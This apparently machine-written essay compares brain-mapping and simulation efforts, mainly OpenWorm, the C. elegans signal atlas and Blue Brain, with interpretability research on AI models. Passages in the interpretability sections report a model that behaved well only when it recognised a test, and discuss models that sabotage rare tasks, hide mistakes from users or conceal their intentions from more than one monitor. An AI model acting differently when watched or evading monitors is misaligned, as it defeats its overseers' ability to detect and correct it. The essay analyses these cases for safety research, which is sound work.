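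Pope thinks sparse wiring helps as well. If a neuron receives few connections and its output depends on whether a tree is present, it helps to have a single neuron upstream that represents trees. In an artificial network, a unit often receives input from every unit in the previous layer and can combine this information from many of them. The worm's 302 neurons could form 90,902 one-way connections, so its roughly 7,000 connections are at most 8 percent of the possible total, compared with 100 percent in a fully connected layer. Brain activity also uses energy, which favors keeping each computation within a small area.

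Some training methods make networks spread information out even more. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the units, perhaps 10 percent, at each training step. A network that stored a concept in one unit would lose it 10 percent of the time. If it stored copies in three units, it would lose all three only one time in a thousand. Pope therefore thinks that dropout is bad for interpretability, and suggests that engineers could get its benefits in other ways.

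The last proposed difference is selection for robustness. A critic of Pope's post argued that brains must survive blows and parasites, so they contain a lot of redundancy, which is why a crude electrode can work. A network without these pressures might look more like the shortest possible program, which is very hard to understand or alter. Pope answered that dropout disrupts networks far more often than blows disrupt brains, and that resistance to parasites should make a brain harder to control. Both may be conflating how easy a function is to influence with how easy it is to understand. Redundancy can make a function easier to influence with an electrode, but it also obscures what any single neuron contributes.

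### What the optimistic view predicts

If missing data was the obstacle in neuroscience, full access to artificial networks should have brought fast progress. A fair comparison has to account for effort, since neuroscientists have had decades and far more people. Interviewing Neel Nanda on 80,000 Hours in 2025, Wiblin estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds. Early successes also attracted funding. According to *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars came in after researchers began using smaller AIs to label combinations of neurons.

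The prediction has so far done poorly for complete explanations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, these still cover only narrow subsets of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Olah's advantages still hold, but the slow progress suggests that missing data was not the only obstacle. If the layout of networks is another obstacle, changing the layout should help even without more data.

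Pope proposes testing this by suppressing the neurons associated with a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Researchers could then train language models with different designs and see which ones let them suppress facts most effectively. They could also train a model to score well on this measure, though Pope warns that it might learn to do so without becoming any easier to understand.

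## The case for aiming at a different kind of understanding

Pessimists and optimists about interpretability mostly share the goal of explaining the whole system from its smallest parts, and disagree about whether anyone can reach it. A third group thinks this is the wrong goal for both brains and artificial networks. The Blue Brain Project, for instance, kept adding biological detail to its model of the cortex, but even a flawless model would have needed explaining. Hendrycks and Hiscott belong partly to this group, since they would rather study AI models from the top down.

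### Marr's three levels

Much of this thinking goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that people can explain an information-processing system at three levels. He illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and addition suits the job because the order of the items should not change the bill, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as storing decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as cogs in an old register or transistors in a new one.

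A cash register that works in binary gives the same totals as a decimal one by different steps, and either set of steps can run on cogs or transistors. Someone who recorded every cog's movement would have a complete description of the hardware but might not notice that the machine was adding.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) argues that both brains and artificial networks need study at all three levels, with different tools for each. It cites the worm as a case where a map of the hardware was not enough. In one of its examples, a researcher studying deception could begin by varying a model's circumstances to learn when it deceives people and what it gains by doing so. The researcher would then find how the model represents the truth, and where in the computation its answer departs from it. The search for the units and weights responsible would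 come last, when the researcher has a much better idea of what to look for.

The top level can mislead, however, because one task usually has many possible algorithms. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) mentions networks that learned clock-style arithmetic by converting numbers into waves, a method few people would have guessed from the task. It also points out that nobody has a precise description of the task in areas such as vision and language. "Predict the next word" describes what a language model's training rewarded, but explains little about what the model is doing when it advises someone on a contract.

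### Explaining how a network learns

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose explaining a network by how it came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who are taught this code understand it. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they tell a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend focusing on the objective (what training rewards), the architecture (how the units connect) and the learning rule (how the weights change after an error).

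Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. They estimate that Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 100 options at each of 800 moves. If each rule halved the number of remaining games, it would take about 5,300 rules to get down to one. But a game with many possible games can still have a simple strategy, since Nim has a short winning rule no matter how many counters are on the table. Better evidence that Go is hard to compress is that people have long tried to distil it into instruction books, largely without success.

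Lillicrap and Kording also use the example of balloons. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so any system with human-like knowledge has to store them one by one. For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains have a compact description like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Such a description works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. This difference is also an objection to Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with weather forecasting.

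If they are right, people who map brains should look for large-scale anatomy and recurring wiring patterns, which genes probably specify. The exact connections between individual neurons more likely result from learning.

For AI safety, the weakness of this approach is that a training recipe doesn't reveal what a particular model has learned. Two models can have identical code but differ in whether they hide mistakes from users, because they learned from different data. Adding the data to the explanation would not help much, since Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody can take in all of it. They also allow that people may eventually understand trained networks, and have no doubt that this would be easier than understanding a brain.

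### Design information in a brain's wiring

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, which backs cheaper brain mapping, drew on Lillicrap and Kording's paper in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Marblestone wants to describe the brain in terms of architectures, learning rules and starting conditions. He sees no need to find the circuit that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, which would be "some incredibly complicated learned pattern". Patel objected that people know these things about language models only because they built the models. Nobody learned them from the weights, which are the equivalent of a connectome.

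Marblestone answered that a connectome would place a huge number of constraints on theories of the brain's design. It could show, for example, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing and visual areas in the same way. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, explains why so much of the design might be visible. It follows Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in dividing the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that directs its learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. A wiring diagram can therefore help show how many separate training signals an animal has and where they go.

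In AI, the corresponding information is in the training code. The weights would still work if engineers deleted that code after training. So a connectome records part of an animal's inherited design as well as what it has learned, while a weights file consists almost entirely of learned values. This is a good reason to map brains even if nobody can simulate them, but it doesn't help interpretability researchers, who usually know the design already and want to explain the learned part. The theory is also far from validated in its details, according to Marblestone.

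### How much detail an explanation needs

Whittington and Dorrell think that we can understand learned algorithms, and that neuroscientists can explain many of them while ignoring most of biology. They separate details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that only keep it running. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't affect which programs can run, whereas the amount of memory does.

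Some of the most successful models in neuroscience use point neurons, which have no dendrites or ion channels, only a level of activity and weighted connections. These models explain how animals track which way they are facing and how dopamine neurons signal reward. Whittington and Dorrell argue that adding just two biological facts, that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy, can explain what individual neurons respond to.

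Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each neuron's energy use is the average of its squared activity. If each neuron represents one quantity, the total is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If one neuron instead represents (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and the other (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, this mixed code carries the same information and uses the same energy. But the second neuron's activity would be negative whenever *s*₂ was larger than *s*₁, and a firing rate can't be negative. Adding 1/√2 to its activity prevents this but raises the total to 7/6, which is 75 percent more. A brain that saves energy will therefore tend to give each quantity its own neuron, which also makes the neurons easier for researchers to read.

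The example has as many neurons as quantities, but a language model that stores more features than it has units cannot give each feature its own unit, however strong the pressure to save energy. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", and most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. When pressed, they guess that ion channels, dendrites and the precise timing of spikes matter little to the algorithm in most known cases. If so, Blue Brain spent much of its effort on details that have little effect on what the cortex computes.

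A study of single neurons in the rat's cortex shows how much simplification can achieve. Neuroscientists began with detailed computer models of these cells, each with thousands of parameters for its shape and electrical properties. They then searched for the fewest features of the input that would predict when a cell spikes after something touches one of an anaesthetised rat's whiskers. Three were enough: where on the cell the active synapses were, how recently they had been active, and whether the cell had itself just fired. In outline, the reduced model is

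P(spike) = *g*(Σ *w*(distance) × *v*(time since input) − penalty for a recent spike)

The sum runs over the active synapses, with separate weightings for excitatory and inhibitory ones, and *g* turns the total into a probability. This model predicted the detailed models' spikes with 97 percent accuracy. It also worked in much the same way for seven model cells of very different shapes.

Simplifying the model made it less general. The result holds for passive touch under anaesthesia, but the model would need further features to cover a rat that is actively moving its whiskers. Another group trained an eight-layer network to imitate a single neuron across all conditions, but that network is too complex to interpret. The 97 percent figure is also a measure of agreement with a simulation, so any error in the detailed models carries over to the simple one.

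The Transmitter's *Not playing around* makes a similar case for tiny models. Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters, imitates people in simple laboratory tasks, such as pressing a button for one colour but not another. Networks of one to four neurons can solve many such tasks. The essay compares Centaur to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was as large as the kingdom it showed. But tiny models cannot reproduce some features of large networks, such as the successive layers in visual networks that represent edges, then shapes, then objects.

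### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Disappointment led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to a similar position. In the December 2025 post announcing their change of approach, they write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. Another is that sparse autoencoders leave a sizeable reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. The team now chooses a long-term safety goal, finds a measurable proxy task on a current model, and tries the simplest methods first.

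Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and they derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

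Hendrycks, commenting on the team's post, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

### Rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that compressed explanations miss rare cases also applies to simplified accounts of this kind. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, someone who predicts each time that it won't will be right 99.99 percent of the time. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar objection in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If a method works but nobody knows why, Gao writes, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working". Gao compares such methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging research by its score on a chosen task can crowd out understanding.

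Nanda's team accept part of this. They warn that a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could pass every test and miss real deception. The Sonnet episode supports both sides. The original tests gave a summary that was accurate only under test conditions, but researchers discovered the error without a full explanation of the model.

A commenter on Gao's post replies that full understanding is not available as an alternative. To be certain of even one answer about a model, researchers would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could overturn that answer. If ambitious researchers settle for explanations that are well supported but fallible, they differ from the pragmatists only in degree. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers have devised.

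Nanda's reply, in the interview with Wiblin, is to combine methods. Detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still be useful alongside other safeguards. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. But a model that has learned to hide its intentions from one monitor may well evade the other for the same reason, in which case the second monitor adds almost nothing. The reply is therefore convincing for accidental failures but much weaker for deliberate concealment. Gao's case for a deeper explanation is also strongest for deliberate concealment, although nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a large model.

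### Where the three views part

Pessimists, optimists and those who want a different kind of explanation disagree about seven questions.

1. Did the worm projects fail for lack of measurements? Optimists think so. Pessimists expect that much of the difficulty would remain even with complete data.
2. Does adding biological detail to a simulation bring anyone closer to an explanation? Blue Brain's strategy assumed that it would, while Whittington and Dorrell expect most details to make little difference to the algorithm.
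3. How much of a brain's function can people predict from its wiring? If simple units connected like a real fly brain behave like one, the missing details matter less than Bargmann and Marder feared.
4. When a model matches a system's behaviour, how much does that reveal about the mechanism? Anyone who accepts a simplified summary needs to know when it can be trusted.
5. Do the usual methods of analysis give correct answers about systems that people already understand, such as a microprocessor? If they don't, better access to a network will not be enough.
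6. What have researchers actually explained with full access to artificial networks? This is the most direct test of the optimists' claim, and of whether partial explanations are useful in practice.
7. Does explanation become harder as networks grow, or do large networks contain regularities that make up for their size?

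## The worm: OpenWorm and what the wiring diagram left out

Optimists think the worm projects failed for lack of measurements. If so, the failure is poor evidence about artificial networks. The projects' history mostly supports the optimists' explanation, but more recent measurements complicate it, because supplying some of the missing numbers did not make the wiring diagram work.

### From the 1986 map to Nemaload

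Plans for a complete simulation began about a decade after the map. Around 1997, a group at the University of Oregon set out to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all of its senses, but published only four papers on parts of the model. A project in Tokyo released only an initial report. Around 2004, a team at Hiroshima University produced a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, the team did not know the connection weights and used a machine-learning algorithm to generate them. Weights found this way produce the right movement but need not resemble the worm's own. Researchers have since trained a simulated worm brain to walk a simulated fly's body.

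OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons, which Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, announced on Twitter on 1 January 2010. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in San Diego, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 they had a team. The project was short of money from the start. A Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign in 2014 raised $121,000.

For his MIT project, Nemaload, Dalrymple planned to activate neurons in living worms with light, whereas OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead ones. He had been almost certain that someone would solve the problem by 2020, but Nemaload ended in 2012 or 2013, depending on the account, without producing a simulation.

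Dalrymple had started before the tools were ready. For decades, researchers had to place an electrode on a neuron by hand to measure its electrical properties, and the practical limit was about three neurons at once, according to Asterisk. The calcium indicators now in standard use, proteins that glow when a neuron is active, arrived between 2013 and 2015. The worm also bends constantly, which made individual neurons hard to track. This history fits the optimists' explanation well.

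### What OpenWorm built

*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's simulation, which is a chain of programs. The program c302 calculates the electrical activity of the neurons and muscle cells. Calcium then rises in the active muscle cells, and the simulation converts it into a contracting force. Another program, Sibernetic, represents the body and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles and calculates how the forces bend the body. Researchers can compare the resulting movement with videos of real worms.

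In the 2018 version, the team set the neurons' activity by hand, so the crawling tested the muscles and body physics but hardly tested the nervous system. Signals travelled only from neurons to body, so the simulated worm could not sense its own posture or anything it touched. Electrode recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, and the team had to estimate the rest from related channels in other animals.

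OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of its current documentation, claims a simulation of crawling with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and body physics, validated against measurements of real worms. The project plans to extend this to all 959 of the worm's non-reproductive cells within about 18 months. The documentation also sets out three levels of testing. Single model cells must match electrode recordings. Across the nervous system as a whole, the influence of each neuron on the others must correlate at above 0.5 with measurements from living worms. Crawling speed, wavelength and frequency must come within 15 percent of real values.

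OpenWorm still lists this last test among its current priorities, and two senior posts, for integration and validation, are vacant. The threshold is also modest, because a correlation of 0.5 means the model accounts for a quarter of the variation in the measured responses (0.5² = 0.25).

Outside assessments are less favourable. Asterisk's 2025 essay finds no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and attributes this to a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues credit OpenWorm with basic locomotion, but not with the worm's ability to follow chemicals, find a preferred temperature or learn. These judgements are compatible with OpenWorm's claim to have a crawling worm. The disagreement is over how much the crawling reveals about the worm's 302 neurons.

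### Two recent models and what their builders fitted

In December 2024 a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published BAAIWorm. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body, but signals travel both ways between neurons and body, so what the simulated worm senses as it moves affects its neurons. The model covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It includes 14 types of ion channel and divides each cell into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long.

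According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team checked five model neurons against electrode recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions, so most of the parameters don't come from measurements of the neuron they describe. The team then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, without requiring each synapse to match the known chemistry. As a result, a connection that is excitatory in the worm may be inhibitory in the model.

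The team compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, this mainly shows that the tuning worked. The simulated worm zigzags forward towards an attractive chemical. It does nothing else and does not learn, as a former worm researcher complains in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*.

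Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, took on a smaller problem. A worm crawls forward, reverses, and crawls forward again at seemingly random moments. Morrison and Young simulated 15 neurons that drive these switches and fed them the recorded activity of 112 others. Each of the 15 follows the equation

τ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + β Σ *W*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + Σ *A*ᵢⱼ max(0, *x*ⱼ)

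Here *x*ᵢ is the neuron's calcium level, and *f*ᵢ is its own tendency to settle into a low or high state. The middle term represents gap junctions, which pull a neuron's level towards those of its neighbours. The last term represents chemical synapses, which in this model act only when the sending neuron is active.

The connectome determined which connections could exist and the relative strengths of the gap junctions, but not the signs and strengths of the synapses, *A*ᵢⱼ. Morrison and Young estimated these by regression from 22 whole-brain recordings, along with β and a bias for each neuron. They then chose τ so that the simulated neurons switched at the same average speed as real ones, so this match in speed is not a prediction.

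The model reproduces the irregular switching and several finer statistics of the recordings. It also offers some explanation of the switching by suggesting which input neurons promote each direction and what gap junctions and synapses each contribute. But in a living worm the 15 neurons also send signals back to the 112, so the recorded inputs already reflect the switches that the model is meant to produce, and some of its success may come from this. Morrison and Young also left out PVC and DVA, which have strong links to locomotion, because the recordings did not include them.

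Both models fill gaps in the wiring diagram by fitting to recordings of ongoing activity. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues consider it "essentially impossible" to work out from such recordings how neurons affect one another, because many different settings produce the same activity. They argue that researchers have to interfere with the neurons and see what changes.

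### Activating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton carried out much of the experiment Dalrymple had described. They engineered worms whose neurons contained a protein that lets light activate the cell, a calcium indicator, and coloured tags to identify each neuron. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope and followed the same procedure.

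1. They aimed a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a single neuron.
2. They recorded calcium levels across the head for the next 30 seconds.
3. They moved on to another neuron, in mostly random order, and continued for up to 40 minutes.
4. They repeated this in 113 animals and averaged the responses for each pair of neurons.

The results cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of those possible in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, counted as functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron changed the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Some of the remaining pairs passed a separate test for having no connection, but many passed neither test, so they may still influence each other. A functional connection can run through several intermediate neurons, so it is not the same thing as a synapse.

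To compare these results with what the wiring diagram predicts, Randi and colleagues built a simulation that took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the genes the neurons express. They then activated the same neurons in the simulation. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the predicted sizes were so inaccurate that *R*² was below zero.

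*R*² compares a model's errors with those of someone who ignores the model and guesses the average every time:

*R*² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has an *R*² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average has an *R*² of 0. Suppose three pairs of neurons respond with strengths of 2, 4 and 6, while the model predicts 3, 3 and 0. The model's squared errors are 1, 1 and 36, totaling 38. Guessing the average, 4, gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, totaling 8. *R*² is then 1 − 38/8, or −3.75. Most of the model's error comes from the pair for which it predicted no response. Randi and colleagues found real cases where neurons responded strongly although the anatomy predicted almost no response.

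They then kept the wiring diagram but let the computer choose the weights and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. Fitting the signs and weights was not enough to predict the worm's activity, although measuring the missing sign and weight was enough in the three-neuron circuit described earlier.

That is some evidence that the worm projects lacked more than the weights. It does not show that complete data would have failed too, because the fitted model made simplifying assumptions and could use only the mapped connections. Measurement also helped. Randi and colleagues used their recorded responses to predict which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms, and these predictions did better than both raw synapse counts and the anatomical simulation. Part of that success came from choosing six particular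 neurons to drive the activity, which improved the results considerably.

The experiment has several limits. The worms could not move, and even when free, these engineered animals crawl at about a fifth of normal speed or less. Calcium changes more slowly than a neuron's voltage, and averaging over 30 seconds hides the order of quick events. Activating neurons one at a time cannot show what happens when two inputs combine. The anatomical simulation relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But the mismatch doesn't depend entirely on the simulation, because many pairs of neurons joined directly by synapses showed no functional connection.

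### Signals outside the synapses

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from extrasynaptic signalling by the diffusing chemicals that Bargmann and Marder had warned about. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release them. The mutants had a smaller share of functional connections, and their activity matched the wiring diagram better than normal worms' activity did, though still poorly.

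A neuron called RID is an example of what the diagram misses. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the anatomical simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Some did so in less than a second, although biologists had generally thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences.

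*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft map of these links. It counts two neurons as connected if one expresses the gene for a neuropeptide, the other expresses a receptor that responds to it in laboratory tests, and their fibres run in the same bundle. More than a third of all possible connections met these conditions, compared with about 2.5 percent for synapses. Only about 5 percent of the pairs linked by neuropeptides also share a chemical synapse. The canal-associated neurons (CAN) have no chemical synapses, but on this map they have many links to the rest of the nervous system.

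The map shows which neurons could communicate, but not which ones do or how strongly, so nobody can simply add it to a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. The worm may also be unusually hard to understand from its wiring diagram. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues point out that signaling by diffusion may suit a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

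### Which obstacles artificial networks share

Researchers studying an artificial network know its weights and their signs. They also do not have to look for hidden chemical channels, because one unit can affect another only through operations in the code. A language model also reads back the text it has written, but researchers can record that text. The optimists are right that the comparison with the worm fails on unknown weights and signs and on hidden channels, two obstacles that account for much of the worm's history.

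When Randi and colleagues repeatedly stimulated the same neuron in a worm, another neuron often responded on some occasions and not on others, and the response sometimes changed sign. They suspect that neuromodulation, learning and differences between animals all contribute. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Artificial networks have a partial counterpart to this variability, because the effect of switching off a unit depends on the input. Researchers can restore exactly the same network state and try again, which nobody can do with a worm, but they still have to find out which of an enormous number of possible inputs change the effect.

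Little money and labour went into simulating the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Larson said in 2021 that the field needed an institute because no single laboratory has all the necessary expertise. Interpretability has also been a small field, so slow progress in either may partly reflect a shortage of people.

The lack of an agreed test of success carries over most directly to interpretability. OpenWorm has its three levels of testing. Asterisk's standard is a simulated worm that reacts like a real one when poked or exposed to light, and whose errors do not build up over time. *Whole Brain Emulation* describes a harder test, in which researchers train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan them, and check whether the simulated worms have kept the difference. The Beijing model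 could pass a test of crawling but would fail this one, because it cannot learn.

Researchers who study an artificial network already have a copy they can run, but they have not agreed on how to test an explanation of it. They can therefore disagree about how much they have explained even when they agree on every measurement.

### Proposals to measure the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues want to measure how every neuron and muscle cell responds to its inputs. They would then combine these input-output functions into a simulation, connect it to a simulated body, and require it to behave like a worm under a range of conditions, stimuli and interventions. At a minimum, it would have to move, feed, lay eggs, defecate and carry out the fixed movements of mating. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the recordings they could make at this scale.

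Aiming a laser at one neuron at a time is slow, so the researchers suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. A flash over the whole animal would then usually activate between one and three neurons. A system of tiny channels would move worms under the microscope automatically. Their calculations with a simple simulated network of 100 neurons suggest that longer recordings improve the model somewhat, and that activating neurons during the recording improves it much more.

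Predicting a worm's neural activity further ahead from passive recordings alone would require many more animals than researchers have used so far. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that accurate predictions for 180 steps would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the predictions would cover only undisturbed activity and would not test what happens when someone interferes.

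Haspel and colleagues estimate that their plan needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, such as ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. That is 250 hours, although the paper gives it as 250 days. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are. They expect one microscope to record 50,000 worms a year, so the recordings would take a little under two years. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that the group had not published a funding proposal.

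A later proposal in The Transmitter adds that researchers should measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same animals. Existing data come from different worms, which makes it hard to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour. Researchers would instead record from a living worm, then preserve it, expand its tissue and map its connections and proteins. They would test the resulting model by removing an ion channel or stimulating a neuron in both the simulation and a real worm. Pessimists do not yet have the evidence they need from work on the worm, but they would if a model built from such complete data still failed.

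Biologists are explaining parts of the worm's behaviour without simulating the whole animal. In a study reported by MIT News in 2026, researchers recorded worms' movements and neural activity together as the animals steered away from unpleasant smells, and traced how circuits turn an odour into a movement.

Haspel and colleagues call prediction "only the first step" and expect explanations to come from experiments on the finished simulation. One option they suggest is to train a separate transformer to imitate each neuron. They would then have to explain about 300 trained networks wired together.

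## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project: what added detail achieved

Biologists studying the worm had a wiring diagram but few of the measurements to go with it. Nobody had even a wiring diagram for the cortex of a rat. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, to simulate rat cortex anyway, by measuring a sample of the tissue and calculating the rest. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) justified including so much detail by arguing that models without it had not been able to explain why the cortex has such an intricate arrangement of cells and synapses. If they were right, a sufficiently detailed simulation should bring an explanation closer.

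### Building a piece of rat cortex

The team used five steps to build a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch from the hind limb in two-week-old rats.

1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain and stained them. In 2,052 of these the stain was clear enough for experts to sort the cells by shape, and the team settled on 55 types. They traced 1,009 cells in three dimensions. Software then restored the branches that slicing had cut off and produced variants with slightly different angles and lengths.
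2. They injected pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and found 11 patterns of firing. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron. For each type, an algorithm searched for the densities of up to 13 kinds of ion channel that best reproduced the recorded spikes. The team discarded models that then responded unrealistically to other stimuli.
3. They counted cells in stained tissue and placed about 31,000 model neurons in the volume, choosing shapes that suited each depth.
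4. Nobody had measured most of the connections, so software located every point where one neuron's axon came close enough to another's dendrite for a synapse to form. It found about 638 million. Real axons form far fewer synapses, so the software deleted most of these points, following rules that brought the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axon into line with laboratory data. About 37 million remained, or one in 17.
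5. They gave each synapse a strength and a rule for how its effect changes during a rapid series of spikes. For most pairs of neuron types nobody had measured the strength, so the team used averages from broader classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells.

Blue Brain's model is a statistical copy, so none of its connections corresponds to a particular connection in any rat. The worm's connectome, by contrast, records which named cell connects to which.

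The model also leaves out most of the fibres that enter this volume from elsewhere in the brain. The team calculated that such fibres form about 147 million of the volume's 184 million synapses, while neurons inside the volume form only about 20 percent. The calculated total was close to the 182 million that the team estimated separately with an electron microscope.

### What the model reproduced

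Markram and colleagues adjusted parameters at the level of single cells and synapses. Published synaptic strengths, for example, gave simulated responses that were too small, so the team raised the strengths roughly threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. But when they compared the whole circuit with recordings from living animals, they left the parameters unchanged, a strategy they call "zero tweak".

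Blue Brain's best result was predicting how calcium, which makes synapses more likely to release transmitter, changes how neurons fire. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as surrounds neurons in a living brain. At the level used for slices, the simulated neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, as neurons in slices do. At the level found in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and firing became irregular. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and found the same change.

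The simulation also suggested why. Lowering calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones, so a drop from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifts the balance between them toward inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Earlier experiments had measured how sensitive each kind of synapse is to calcium, so the prediction was about how tens of thousands of neurons would behave together. This is the kind of explanation interpretability researchers want, because a person can follow it and its prediction could have failed.

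The model matched living animals less closely. To imitate the flick of a whisker, the team sent one pulse through 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, much as in anaesthetised rats. However, fewer of the simulated neurons responded by firing less. As in real cortex, some neurons fired in step with the population ("choristers") and others fired independently of it ("soloists"), but the model had somewhat too many choristers. The team also found trios of neurons that fired in a precise, repeating order.

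These results depended on the simulated calcium level. The team usually ran the simulations at about 1.25 millimolar, near the level at which the circuit switches between bursts and irregular firing. The precise trios vanished when the team reduced it to 1.0. Measured levels in living brains are 0.9 to 1.1 millimolar, rising to between 1.2 and 1.3 as an animal falls asleep.

The model did not reproduce the alternation between active and quiet states seen in living cortex. It also lacked gap junctions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulation. Its synapses could not change strength lastingly, so researchers could not use it to study learning. It had no body and almost no surrounding brain, so they also could not test whether it could do what this piece of cortex does for a rat.

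It is harder to say what the detail explained. In one test, the excitatory inputs to different neurons rose and fell together, but inhibitory inputs cancelled them out, so the neurons fired largely independently. Theorists had already used more abstract models to show that this could happen and explain why. The detailed model usefully confirmed that it also happens under more realistic assumptions.

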